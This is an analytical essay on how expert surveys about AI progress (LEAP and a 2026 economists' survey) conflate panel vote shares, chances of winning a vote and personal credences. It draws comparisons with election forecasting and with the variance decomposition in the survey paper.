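titotal illustrated the vote-share question with a panel of 57 and a forecaster who has a 23% credence in rapid progress. According to the essay, this forecaster expects 49 panelists to choose rapid if progress is rapid and 13 if it is slow. Her best answer is then 20 people, or 35% of the panel, if the surveyor penalises squared error, and 11 people, or 20%, if the surveyor penalises absolute error.

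The answers don't follow from the numbers. With 49 and 13, the mean is

0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 = 21.3,

and the median is 13, because the slow case has more than half of the probability. titotal's answers do follow from 51 and 11, which are 90% and 20% of 57 in whole people. These are the percentages that the essay uses a little earlier for the panel's chance of picking rapid, so 49 and 13 are probably a slip. With the corrected numbers, the mean is

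0.23 × 51 + 0.77 × 11 = 20.2,

and the median is 11. A footnote in the essay explains that 49 and 13 needn't add up to 57 because they belong to different situations. That's right, and it is equally true of 51 and 11.

The slip doesn't weaken titotal's argument, since either pair gives an answer well above 23%, but it matters when working backwards to a probability. Using the corrected mean and the corrected pair, the formula gives (20.2 − 11)/(51 − 11), which is the original 23%. Using the stated answer of 20 and the printed pair, it gives (20 − 13)/(49 − 13), or 19%. Using the absolute-error answer of 11 and the corrected pair, it gives zero, because that answer doesn't reflect the 23% chance that progress is rapid.

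### From vote shares to the winner of the vote

The plurality question has a formula of the same shape. Let H be the probability that rapid wins the vote if it is the best match, and F the probability that it wins if it isn't. The forecaster's probability that rapid wins is

q = pH + (1 − p)F,

and so p = (q − F)/(H − F). titotal's forecaster, with H at 90% and F at 20%, arrives at 36%. If the panel has a 10% chance of error in either direction, the answer is 28%.

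Before rounding, titotal's vote-share answer is also 36%, but only because the essay uses 90% and 20% both as vote shares and as probabilities that rapid wins the vote. A forecaster who expects 90% of the panel to recognise rapid progress should be much more than 90% sure that rapid will win the vote.

How much more depends on how the panelists' errors are related. Suppose first that they vote independently, and that each chooses rapid with probability h if it fits best and f if it doesn't. With two scenarios and 57 panelists, rapid needs 29 votes to win. The table shows what a forecaster with a 23% credence should answer under various assumptions.

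| Chance that each panelist chooses rapid if it fits best | Chance if it doesn't | Vote-share answer | Plurality answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 36% | 23% |
| 60% | 40% | 45% | 26% |
| 55% | 45% | 47% | 35% |
| 45% | 5% | 14% | 5% |

In the first row, the wrong scenario would need more than twice its expected number of votes to win, so the panel almost never errs and the plurality answer equals the credence. Even in the second row, where two panelists in five get it wrong, the majority is right about 94% of the time and the plurality answer is only three points too high. Individual errors usually don't change which scenario wins, even though each one changes the vote share.

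The third row shows that this stops working when the panel is nearly split in either case. In the last row, the panelists are so cautious that fewer than half are expected to choose rapid progress even when it fits best. The panel would then usually miss rapid progress, and a larger panel would miss it more often.

The panelists' errors probably won't be independent. Panelists will read the same descriptions and news, and a misleading demonstration or an ambiguous sentence could push many of them the same way. Ines allowed for this, so her plurality answer was 26%. If she had expected the same average number of votes but independent errors, the chance of a wrong verdict would have been well under 1%, and her plurality answer would have been 20%.

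With three scenarios, the right one only needs to come first, and it does in every column of the three matrices considered earlier. A large panel of independent voters would therefore choose the right scenario in every case, and a forecaster's plurality answers would match her credences. For the panel that favours the middle option, she would answer 39%, 33% and 28%, whereas the vote-share question would have made moderate look like the favourite. But the plurality question would also fail if the panel favoured the middle more strongly. If 55% of the panel chose moderate and 40% chose rapid in a world where rapid fitted best, moderate would win, and even a forecaster who was certain of rapid progress would have to say that rapid would probably lose.

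A plurality answer is therefore easier to interpret than a vote share if the reader trusts the panel to reach the right verdict. If the forecaster puts the chance of a wrong verdict at no more than 10% in either direction, a plurality answer of 23% implies a credence between 14% and 26%. To get limits that tight from a vote share, the reader would have to assume that hardly any individual panelist would err.

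### When respondents answer different questions

All of this supposes that the respondents answered the question on the page, which Mathers, for one, did not.

Suppose a reader knew that all the experts expected 90% hits and 20% false alarms. If everyone predicted vote shares, the average answer of 23% would imply an average credence of 4%. If everyone ignored the panel and gave their own credence, the average credence would be 23%. If half did each, and the two halves had the same beliefs about AI, it would be 15%. So even a reader who knew the response matrix exactly could only place the average credence between 4% and 23%, depending on how many experts misread the question.

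Misreading the question can also pull the average down. In Bouchard's volcano example, people reported the most likely vote share instead of the mean. Someone who gives rapid progress a 40% chance and is certain that every panelist will choose correctly would then answer zero, because the most likely outcome is that nobody votes for rapid. If everyone in a survey had those beliefs, and about 57% reported the mean while the rest reported the most likely share, the average would be 23%, even though they all believed the chance was 40%.

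The individual answers offer some hints, but each has more than one explanation. A quarter of the LEAP experts gave rapid progress 10% or less. If they had been predicting the mean vote of a panel with a 20% false-alarm rate, they would have answered at least 20%, even if they were certain that progress would not be rapid. They may have been giving their credences, or they may equally have been predicting votes but assuming a lower false-alarm rate.

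One expert might predict a 23% vote share because she has a 4% credence in the scenario and expects many false alarms, while another predicts 23% because that is his credence. Their answers are the same, so no statistical analysis of those answers could tell them apart, even with a larger sample. Researchers would have to ask the same people a further question.

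## Elections, where a predicted share can be turned into a probability

Election forecasters routinely turn a predicted share of the vote into a probability. If a forecaster expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote and knows how far off such forecasts usually are, she can work out the chance that the candidate gets more than half. She doesn't need a response matrix, because whoever gets more votes wins the election by definition, whereas the scenario that wins a panel's vote might not be the best match.

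### From an expected share to a chance of winning

The usual assumption is that forecast errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Its standard deviation, σ, measures how large the errors tend to be. About two-thirds of results fall within one σ of the forecast, and about 95% fall within two. In a race between two candidates, a candidate with an expected share s loses only if the forecast is too high by more than s − 50%. The chance of winning is therefore

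Φ((s − 50%) / σ),

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its centre. A candidate expected to get 55% has 5 points to spare. If σ is 3 points, that is 1.67 standard deviations and the chance of winning is 95%. If σ is 6 points, it is only 0.83 standard deviations and the chance is 80%.

| Expected share | Chance of winning if σ is 2 points | If σ is 3 points | If σ is 6 points |
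|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 84% | 75% | 63% |
| 55% | 99% | 95% | 80% |
| 60% | over 99% | over 99% | 95% |

Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020), in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, describe a "persistent confusion" between a candidate's share of the vote and their chance of winning. They point out that 60% of the vote is a landslide, but a 60% chance of winning means the race is nearly tied.

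A candidate's predicted vote share and chance of winning match when both are 50%, as they roughly were in 2024. According to *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025), the New York Times predicted a popular vote of 49% to 48% for Kamala Harris over Donald Trump, and the forecaster Nate Silver gave each an even chance of winning. Away from 50%, the formula gives matching numbers only if σ is about 40 points, which would be absurd for a national election.

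With realistic values of σ, tiny changes in the expected share change the probability a lot. Gelman (2024), in *Why forecast an election that's too close to call*, estimates that a change of about 0.4 percentage points in the national vote corresponds to a change of ten percentage points in win probability. Most polls have a margin of error of around three points, so they can't detect a change that small.

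### The 2020 forecasts

In its final forecast for the 2020 presidential election, FiveThirtyEight, the forecasting site Silver founded, predicted that Joe Biden would get 53.4% of the vote and Trump 45.4%. It gave Biden a 97.4% chance of winning the popular vote and an 89.2% chance of winning the presidency, according to the copy of its data in Qodex's *Select All*, a software documentation page.

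The second chance is lower because the Electoral College chooses the president. Each state has a fixed number of electors, and almost every state gives all of them to whoever wins there. A candidate can therefore win the most votes nationally and still lose. Gelman and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that Biden needed 51.7% of the two-party vote (the votes for Biden and Trump only) instead of 50%. With an expected share of 54% and a σ of 2 points, his chance was then

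Φ((54 − 51.7) / 2) = 87.5%.

The same approximation fits FiveThirtyEight's figures well. Biden's expected share of the two-party vote was 54.1%, and his chance of passing 50% was 97.4%, so σ must be about 2.1 points. With that σ, his 89.2% chance of winning the presidency implies that he needed about 51.5% of the two-party vote.

The Economist's forecast shows how much σ matters. *Post-election post* (2020) gives The Economist's final 95% interval for Biden's share as 51.6% to 57.1%. The midpoint is almost the same as FiveThirtyEight's forecast, but the interval implies a smaller σ. Fox 5 NY's *Election Forecasts* (2020) lists The Economist as giving Biden a 97% chance of becoming president.

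| | Expected share of two-party vote | Implied σ | Chance of winning the presidency |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | 54.1% | 2.1 points | 89% |
| The Economist | 54.4% | 1.4 points | 97% |

Biden won with 52.2% of the two-party vote, according to the official figures in Hill's *Forecast Error*. Both forecasts were about two points too high, an error of roughly one σ for FiveThirtyEight and one and a half for The Economist. The election was closer than Biden's 4.4-point national lead suggests, because he led by only 0.6 points in Wisconsin, which The Conversation's *Joe Biden wins US presidential election* (2020) identified as the state likely to have decided the outcome. If his lead had been 0.6 points smaller everywhere, he would have tied in Wisconsin with about 51.9% of the national two-party vote.

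### Where σ comes from

A poll's stated margin of error is a poor guide to σ because it usually covers only chance variation in who is sampled. Gelman and colleagues report that American state polls have missed the results by about twice their stated margins. Averaging many polls doesn't necessarily help, because they can all be wrong in the same direction. *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling* (2022) estimates that polls overstated Democratic support by about two points in both the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections.

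Forecasters learn about such errors by comparing old polls with results, but what they learn may apply only to similar polls. *Survey statistics total margin of error II* (2026) repeats a warning that the factor of two doesn't generalise. A small, carefully drawn random sample has a larger stated margin of error than a huge sample of volunteers, but its total error tends to be smaller.

σ also depends on how far away the election is. *Mathematical Politics* (2025) considers a candidate with 52% support. She is almost certain to win if the election is tomorrow, or if it is in a year and voters will learn very little in the meantime. The more they might learn, the less certain her win becomes, though in the paper's model her chance always stays above 52%.

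Even for elections, the historical record is too short to determine which forecaster gives the best probabilities. Gelman and colleagues calculate that if ten independent events each have a 70% chance, the proportion that happen has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so five to nine successes would be consistent with the forecast. Ten presidential elections would take 40 years, and state results add less information than the same number of independent events would, because a forecast that is wrong in one state is often wrong in others too.

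Predicted vote shares are easier to check than win probabilities because each election shows the size of the error. If a forecaster predicts 54% of the vote for a candidate who then wins in a landslide, she has made a large error that we would miss if we checked only who won. This is why Gelman and colleagues prefer to model the vote share first and derive the chance of winning from it.

### Asking voters who will win

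Pollsters usually ask people who they plan to vote for. *Forecasting Elections* (Rothschild and Wolfers, 2012) compared this with asking people who they think will win, which requires them to predict how others will vote.

Rothschild and Wolfers took their main data from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey in which the same people answered both questions, typically a month before the election. One question was which presidential candidate would win the respondent's state. They had answers from 13,208 people about 345 state races, in ten elections between 1952 and 2008. For each question, they counted the candidate named by a majority of a state's respondents as the predicted winner.

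Expectations picked the right winner in 279 races (81%) and intentions in 239 (69%). The two questions pointed to different candidates in 77 races, and expectations were right in 60 of them. (A later passage in the same draft counts 76 such races and puts the success rate at 76% instead of 78%.)

The proportion of people who expect a candidate to win is neither the candidate's vote share nor the chance of winning. To get from expectations to vote shares, Rothschild and Wolfers assumed that each respondent has a noisy impression of the candidate's final share, v. These impressions are right on average but vary from person to person with a standard deviation that they estimated at 15 points. A respondent expects the candidate to win if their own impression is above 50%. The proportion who expect a win is then

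x = Φ((v − 50%) / 15%),

and solving for the vote share gives

v = 50% + 15% × Φ⁻¹(x),

where Φ⁻¹ is Φ in reverse. If two-thirds of the population expect the Democrat to win, the formula gives the Democrat 56.5% of the vote. The chance of winning requires the earlier formula and a different σ, which measures the error of the final forecast instead of the spread of individual impressions. If that σ is 4 points, the chance is 95%. So a single survey result of 67% corresponds to a vote share of 56.5% and a win probability of 95%.

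In the 311 races before 2008, shares calculated this way missed the result by an average of 6.7 points, compared with 11.5 points for the raw intention figures. Much of the difference came from the very small samples, averaging 38 people per state. After Rothschild and Wolfers adjusted both methods for sample size and bias, the average errors were 4.2 points for the calculated shares and 5.6 points for the intention figures.

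They attribute the remaining advantage to what people know about each other. A typical respondent was as well informed as someone who had polled 11 random voters, a poll with a standard error of 15 points. Friends tend to vote alike, so each one adds less information, and allowing for this raises the estimate to 20 people. Asking 38 respondents whom they expect to win therefore draws on the intentions of many more than 38 voters.

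Respondents were also biased towards their own side, with 71% expecting their preferred candidate to win the state. Some of this bias would occur without wishful thinking, since a person's own vote is part of their evidence. The model accounts for about half of the gap between the two parties' supporters.

### How well the result has held up

Rothschild and Wolfers assembled a second set of polls from several countries, most with about 1,000 respondents. In the last 90 days before an election, expectations correctly predicted the winner in 83% of polls and intentions in 76%. Between 90 and 180 days before, the figures were 74% and 56%. But more than 180 days before, expectations were right in only 48% of polls and intentions in 63%.

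This reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because 86 of the 205 early polls came from two Australian elections in which expectations did very badly. In the other 119, expectations were right about 65% of the time and intentions about 60%. Even so, there is little sign that expectations have a large advantage that far ahead. In the paper's test on 34 states in 2008, which used a model fitted to earlier elections, expectations also did better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

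Later work mostly supports them. In a London School of Economics blog post, Graefe (LSE, 2014) reported that expectations predicted vote shares better than intention polls, prediction markets, experts or statistical models over the last 100 days of seven American presidential campaigns between 1988 and 2012. On average, the error of expectations was less than half that of intention polls. The University of Southern California's 2020 tracking poll (USC Dornsife, 2020) also asked how people's social circles would vote. While states were still counting, the pollsters wrote that this question had predicted a much closer race than their main estimates and might prove the most accurate of the four types they had tested.

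These results support Karger's view that knowing what people expect their peers to do is useful, at least for predicting a vote. But a month before an election, voters know a good deal about how their friends will vote. LEAP's respondents in 2025 were predicting judgments about AI systems that nobody had seen, and their colleagues couldn't have told them how they themselves would vote in 2030.

### Why the method does not transfer to an AI panel

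Nobody knows the right σ for a panel's vote on AI, because there are no similar earlier votes to estimate it from. Suppose a forecaster predicts that 23% of the panel will choose rapid progress. The normal formula gives a less than 1% chance of a majority for rapid progress if σ is 10 points, but an 18% chance if σ is 30 points.

The bell curve may also be the wrong shape. National election results usually fall near a single expected value, but a forecaster might expect a panel to vote one way if AI progresses rapidly and a very different way if it doesn't. Ines, for example, expected rapid to get 42 votes out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 20 votes. The normal formula would give rapid a 35% chance of winning, but her own probabilities for the four possible outcomes gave it 26%.

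Replacing the bell curve with the correct distribution would recover the 26%, but not her 20% credence that the rapid scenario would be the best match. The institute can count its panelists' votes in 2030 as exactly as officials count election ballots, but each vote will depend on how a panelist reads the scenarios and judges the state of AI.

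## The 2026 economists' survey, which asked which scenario would get the most votes

A second survey from the institute behind LEAP reused the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, but asked which would get the most votes from a panel instead of how many votes each would get. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) studied what experts expected AI to do to the American economy by 2030 and 2050, and how much this depended on the pace of AI progress. Between October 2025 and the end of February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Murphy, who had defended the LEAP question alongside Karger, was a co-author.

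### The question and what came with it

Respondents imagined a panel of AI experts, economists and policy specialists choosing the best-matching scenario at the end of 2030. They then gave the probability that each scenario would be "the most commonly selected option among the panel of experts".

The survey asked a plurality question, and its instructions were clearer than LEAP's. They told respondents to consider any uncertainty they had about AI capabilities in 2030 and about how much experts would disagree over any given level of capability. A respondent who does this makes the same calculation that took Ines from 20% to 26%.

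The survey still used much of LEAP's surrounding text, including the misleading instruction to select the scenario that best represents their views. It described the panel less precisely than LEAP did, telling respondents which professions were included but not the panel's size or the proportion from each profession. It also asked respondents to imagine a vote, whereas LEAP had announced a real one.

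The question also came with the preliminary LEAP averages from 2025, which were 29.8% for slow, 47.9% for moderate and 22.3% for rapid. The text correctly introduced these figures as percentages of panelists. The LEAP report of 10 November presented nearly the same figures as probabilities, when the economists' survey had already been running for weeks. If this text was in the survey from the start, the institute described the LEAP question correctly to the economists before misdescribing it in the report. The timing also suggests that the plurality wording wasn't a response to Bouchard's criticism, which came later.

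Respondents could have anchored on the LEAP averages, giving answers closer to those numbers than they otherwise would have. The averages were a poor starting point because they were vote shares, and respondents were asked for chances of winning. Someone who accepted the averages as a forecast of the vote would expect moderate to beat slow by 18 points. If the standard deviation of the error in that lead is 20 points, the election formula gives moderate an 82% chance of finishing ahead of slow. Someone who mistook the averages for probabilities would have started from a 48% chance for moderate. The economists' average for moderate was 47.4%, which looks like anchoring, but their averages for slow and rapid were eight or nine points away from the figures they had seen.

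The survey also contained five questions that didn't involve a panel. For each, respondents chose which of three statements about AI's effects by 2050, on matters such as growth, jobs and inequality, was closest to their own views. The researchers could have asked about the scenarios this way too, though picking one statement doesn't show how likely a respondent thinks the others are.

### From the likely winner to a "chance"

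On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance of winning the vote, the moderate scenario 47.4% and the rapid scenario 14.0%. Moderate and rapid together came to 61%, compared with 62% among AI experts, 55% among superforecasters and 59% among the public.

When the researchers described these results, they left out the panel. Karger and colleagues write that they asked respondents for their "subjective probability" of each scenario coming about. The Forecasting Research Institute's online summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, begins by saying that economists assign a 14% chance to the rapid scenario "materializing". Further down, it refers to the scenario that would "most closely match" the world in 2030, which restores the qualifier Bouchard had asked for in the LEAP report but still doesn't mention the panel's vote.

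Journalists and commentators had little chance of describing the results more accurately. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) says the average economist sees "a 61 percent chance" of moderate or rapid progress. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* says its chart of the results shows the probability that each group assigned to the scenarios.

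Some accounts also wrongly describe respondents as choosing a scenario. Wladawsky-Berger writes that they predicted AI progress "by choosing among three scenarios", and InvestmentNews mentions two respondents who both "chose" the rapid one. Readers could easily conclude that 14% of economists had picked rapid progress as their forecast. The mistake may come from the leftover instruction, since Karger and colleagues repeat it in their introduction, saying that forecasters had to select the scenario that best represented their views.

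The 14% may differ from the probability economists would give to rapid being the best match, because the panel could choose wrongly. If every economist thought the panel had at most a 10% chance of a wrong verdict on rapid, in either direction, their average probability for rapid being the best match would be between 4% and 16%. By the same reasoning, their average for slow would be between 32% and 43%, leaving between 57% and 68% for moderate and rapid together. The finding that economists expect more than slow progress would therefore still hold. The 14% is less reliable, because a small chance that the panel wrongly declares progress rapid could account for most of it.

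The 61% is the probability economists gave to either moderate or rapid getting the most votes, not the probability that most of the panel will choose one of the two. If slow gets 40% of the votes, moderate 35% and rapid 25%, slow wins even though 60% of the panel chose a faster scenario. Economists who allowed for split votes like this would put the probability of a combined majority for moderate and rapid above 61%.

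### The same scenarios in LEAP's February 2026 wave

Between 9 February and 2 March 2026, LEAP's panel answered an abridged version of the economists' survey that still included the scenarios. The table gives the median answer from each survey, with the economists' first and LEAP's second.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All experts | 30% / 24% | 50% / 50% | 10% / 20% |
| Economists | 40% / 25% | 50% / 50% | 10% / 20% |
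| AI industry and policy experts | 30% / 20% | 50% / 55% | 15% / 23% |
| Superforecasters | 41% / 26% | 46% / 54% | 10% / 15% |
| General public | 30% / 28% | 45% / 49% | 19% / 20% |

Wording could explain the gap only if LEAP asked a different question from the economists' survey, and it is unclear from the description of the wave whether it did. An abridged version of the survey would probably keep the question about which scenario would get the most votes. In that case, both groups answered the same question, and wording doesn't explain the gap. But LEAP might have kept its own vote-share question to allow comparison with the 2025 results. The researchers call both sets of answers probabilities, but this doesn't settle which question LEAP asked, because the institute had already used that word for vote shares.

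Suppose the LEAP wave did ask for vote shares. In a simple model, 70% of a panel chooses the best-matching scenario and the other 30% splits evenly between the remaining two. A forecaster's predicted vote share for a scenario is then 15% plus 0.55 times her credence that it will be the best match. If the panel is large and its members err independently, her probability that the scenario will get the most votes equals that credence. Asking for this probability should therefore give higher figures than asking for vote shares when her credence is above one-third, and lower figures when it is below.

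The model, applied to the LEAP medians for all experts, predicts plurality answers of 16% for slow, 64% for moderate and 9% for rapid. The economists' survey found 30%, 50% and 10%. The prediction is off by one point for rapid and by 14 points for each of the other two. Moderate should have gained the most from the plurality wording but gained nothing, and in three of the four separate groups it was lower in the economists' survey than in LEAP.

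A panel that errs more often in one direction fits better. In the response matrix below, for example, panelists who err are more likely to overrate progress than underrate it.

| | Slow fits best | Moderate fits best | Rapid fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for slow | 70% | 5% | 5% |
| Votes for moderate | 25% | 75% | 20% |
| Votes for rapid | 5% | 20% | 75% |

Suppose a forecaster's probabilities match the economists' averages of 38.6% for slow, 47.4% for moderate and 14.0% for rapid. That forecaster would expect this panel to vote 30% for slow, 48% for moderate and 22% for rapid. These figures match, to the nearest percentage point, the preliminary LEAP averages from 2025, when the question was certainly about vote shares. The same beliefs could therefore produce both results, and the change of wording could in principle explain the whole difference. But a response matrix has enough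 adjustable entries to fit almost any three averages, so the match is not evidence that anyone expected such a panel.

The spread of the answers offers another test. Predicted vote shares should vary less from person to person than plurality answers do, since even someone who rules a scenario out will expect it to get some votes. For the slow scenario, the middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 18% to 60% in the economists' survey and from 12% to 31% in LEAP. For the moderate scenario, the ranges were 30% to 60% in the economists' survey and 40% to 60% in LEAP. LEAP's range was narrower in both cases, which is the direction that different wording would produce. For the rapid scenario, however, LEAP's range was wider, at 10% to 30% compared with 5% to 20%.

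The public's medians differed by no more than four points between the two surveys, which is evidence against wording as the main cause. If LEAP had asked the public for vote shares and they had answered accordingly, the simple model would convert their 49% for the moderate scenario into a 62% probability that it gets the most votes, but the economists' survey found 45%. Perhaps members of the public ignored the panel in both surveys and gave their own beliefs, and experts may have done the same.

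The two surveys also differed in whom they asked. Economists made up 57% of the experts in the economists' survey but only 23% in LEAP. That can't fully explain the gap between the surveys on rapid progress, because the gap was just as large between their economists alone. But LEAP had recruited leading economists of AI, whereas only about a third of the economists in the other survey came from that field, and most of the rest worked on growth and technology more generally. Economists who specialize in AI may well expect more from it.

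Timing could also explain the gap, since some economists answered four months before anyone in the LEAP wave. Anchoring on the displayed averages is a less likely cause of the economists' low figure for the rapid scenario. They had seen an average of 22.3% and still gave a median of 10%, so any anchoring would have narrowed the gap. LEAP's returning panelists may have tried to stay consistent with their answers from 2025. To separate these causes, the institute would have to randomly assign the two wordings within one sample.

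### Scenario weights in the economic findings

Respondents to the economists' survey also forecast growth and other outcomes for the American economy, first unconditionally (given everything they believed) and then assuming each scenario. The median economist expected growth of 2.5% a year unconditionally and 3.5% by 2050 in the rapid scenario. Economists' median forecasts for growth in 2030 in the rapid scenario were fairly similar across the two surveys, at 3.3% in the economists' survey and 3.0% in LEAP.

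Karger and colleagues then asked whether experts disagree about the economy because they disagree about the pace of AI progress or because they disagree about what advanced AI would do. They used a variance decomposition, which splits the total variation in a set of forecasts into parts with different causes. Suppose we pick a forecaster at random, choose either "rapid" or "slow or moderate" according to her scenario probabilities, and draw a growth rate from her forecast for that case. The growth rates drawn this way will vary because each forecaster is uncertain about which scenario will happen and how fast the economy would grow in it, and because forecasters disagree with each other about both.

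The researchers illustrate the method with two invented forecasters. Forecaster A gives the rapid scenario a 40% probability and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% probability and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. For both forecasters, the standard deviation is 0.9 percentage points for the rapid forecast and 0.6 for the non-rapid one.

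Averaged over the two, the probability of rapid is 25%. Expected growth is 7.6% in rapid cases, because A supplies four-fifths of them, and 2.24% in the rest. The variance between the scenarios is therefore

0.25 × 0.75 × (7.6 − 2.24)² = 5.39,

which is 89% of the total variance of 6.05. Most of that 89% comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty about which scenario will occur, and the rest from the disagreement between 40% and 10%.

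If the 40% and 10% are plurality answers from two people who think the panel has a 10% chance of error in either direction, the formula for plurality answers gives credences of 37.5% and zero. Forecaster B is certain that progress won't be rapid, and her entire 10% is the chance that the panel will get it wrong. The table compares the original and corrected examples and shows the survey's actual result for experts' forecasts of growth in 2030.

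| Source of variance | Example | Example with corrected weights | Experts, growth in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 7.8% | 8.1% | 79.1% |
| Disagreement about growth in a given scenario | 3.1% | 0.6% | 15.5% |
| Own uncertainty about the scenario | 78.4% | 70.3% | 5.1% |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 10.7% | 21.1% | 0.4% |

Correcting the weights doubles the share of variance that comes from disagreement about the scenario, and the paper's conclusion depends on that share being small. Plurality answers understate this disagreement because an error-prone panel pulls everyone's answer towards the middle. In the survey data, disagreement about growth within a scenario accounts for 15.5% of the variance and disagreement about the scenario for only 0.4%. For growth in 2050, the figures are 26.3% and 0.3%. InvestmentNews explains the finding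 with two economists who both see a 20% chance of rapid AI progress but disagree radically about how it would affect growth.

The conclusion still holds if the weights are misread. If the panel would declare progress rapid with probability H when it is and F when it isn't, differences in credence are multiplied by H − F in the plurality answers. Undoing this multiplies the variance of the weights by 1/(H − F)². With a 10% chance of error in either direction, that raises the 0.4% to about 0.6%. To raise it to 15.5%, H − F would have to be about 0.16, meaning the panel could hardly tell rapid progress from anything else.

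The weights have so little influence because experts expected only modestly faster growth in the rapid scenario. With a weight of 14% and a gap of one percentage point in growth, the variance between scenarios is 0.14 × 0.86 × 1² = 0.12. This is about 5% of the total variance of roughly 2.25, close to what the researchers found. Even a weight of 50% would raise that share only to about 10%. In the invented example, the weights mattered a great deal because the gap was more than five points.

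The weights and the growth forecasts may also describe different events. The decomposition is valid only if a respondent's 14% is her probability of the event she assumes when forecasting growth. But the 14% is her probability that a panel will choose the rapid scenario over the other two, which could happen if progress only just passes the midpoint between moderate and rapid, or if the panel makes a mistake. When she forecasts growth "assuming the rapid AI progress scenario", she probably pictures the world the scenario describes, where AI outperforms every freelance software engineer. Growth would presumably be slower in many of the worlds where the panel chooses rapid.

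The weights also enter the calculation a second time. Respondents gave a full range of outcomes only for their unconditional forecast and for the rapid scenario, so the researchers had to infer the range for slow or moderate progress by assuming that each person's answers were consistent. An incorrect weight can make consistent beliefs look impossible. Consider an economist who gives rapid a credence of 5% and otherwise shares forecaster A's expectations about growth. If she thinks the panel has a 10% chance of error in either direction, the right answer to the plurality question is

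0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14%.

Her unconditional growth forecast has a mean of 2.3% and a variance of 2.1. With a weight of 14% on the rapid scenario, the gap between the scenarios alone would produce a variance of 5.3, so no forecast for slow or moderate progress could reconcile her answers. For growth in 2030, the decomposition leaves out 7% of the economists and 22% of the AI experts. If they were left out because their answers were inconsistent, some of them may simply have answered the plurality question as written.

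## The 2026 panel questions on AGI and on the size of AI's impact

In LEAP's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked the same panelists several kinds of question. They predicted whether a majority of the panel would ever agree that AGI exists, gave their own probabilities for how much AI will have changed society by 2040, and forecast a benchmark result that an outside organisation publishes.

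### A majority that agrees AGI exists

The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. To qualify, a commercially available system would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. It would also have to cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both answered 80%.

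The formula for plurality answers also works for a majority question. Here H is the probability that a majority agrees at some point if AGI exists before 2100, and F is the probability that a majority agrees if it doesn't.

If AGI arrives in 2045 and the panel is slow to recognise it, the panel still has 55 years to correct its mistake before the deadline. H should therefore be close to 100%, unless AGI arrives very late in the century or panelists take the word "every" in the definition literally. But the panel can't correct a mistaken judgment that AGI has arrived, because a majority has to form only once, so F could be substantial.

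Even a substantial F makes little difference to an answer as high as 80%. If H is 100% and F is 10%, the forecaster's credence is

(0.80 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 78%,

and if F is 25%, it is 73%. With H at 100% and F at 10%, an answer of 14%, the economists' average for rapid progress, would imply a credence of only 4%. False alarms can happen only if AGI doesn't arrive, and someone who answers 80% thinks that is fairly unlikely.

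The panel's role matters more for the date forecasts. Panelists also gave the year in which they expected a majority to agree that AGI exists, assuming one ever does, and the experts' median was 2050. If they expected their colleagues to take three years to recognise AGI, they were predicting its arrival in 2047. The superforecasters' median year for the vote was also 2047, so different assumptions about the panel's speed could explain the whole gap between the two groups.

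In a footnote to the same announcement, the institute defines AGI differently, as a commercial system that outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This definition sets a higher standard of human performance and has no cost limit, so the 80% does not apply to it.

### From a conditional year to an unconditional one

The institute summarised the experts' answers as "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". This omits the panel and the condition that a majority forms before 2100. The year 2050 is a conditional median, which splits the probability in half only after setting aside the 20% chance that no majority forms before 2100. The unconditional probability of a majority by a given year is 80% of the conditional probability.

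| By | If a majority forms before 2100 | Unconditionally |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

A forecaster with these beliefs thinks there will probably not be a majority by 2050. Her unconditional median is the year in which the right-hand column reaches 50%. In that year the middle column is at 0.50/0.80 = 62.5%, halfway between its values for 2050 and 2065. If the probability rises steadily between those years, her median is around 2057.

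The gap is larger for people who doubt AGI will ever come. A sceptic might give AGI a 10% chance and think that current methods will either succeed soon or never. Her conditional median could be 2035, which would make her sound more bullish than the typical expert. But she would give a majority by 2050 at most a 10% chance, and she would have no unconditional median before 2100.

The table treats the median expert as one person, although the expert with the middle probability may not be the one with the middle year. Consider three experts:

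| | Majority before 2100 | By 2050, if one forms before 2100 | By 2050, unconditionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Second expert | 80% | 40% | 32% |
| Third expert | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 32% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, but the median of the experts' actual beliefs is 32%. With other numbers, the product could be too low instead. The multiplication is exact if ranking the experts by how confident they are of AGI gives the same order as ranking them by how soon they expect it, because then the same expert gives the median answer to both questions. That may be roughly true of LEAP's experts. The institute could check by multiplying each expert's answers before taking the median.

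Even as a rough figure, a 20% chance of an AGI majority by 2039 is hard to reconcile with LEAP's February wave, in which the median expert gave the rapid scenario 20% for the end of 2030. The rapid scenario is in most respects more demanding than AGI, since it also requires capable household robots and doesn't allow AI to cost more than human labour. If experts had meant that it had a 20% chance of happening by 2030, they should have put AGI by 2030 at nearly 20% too.

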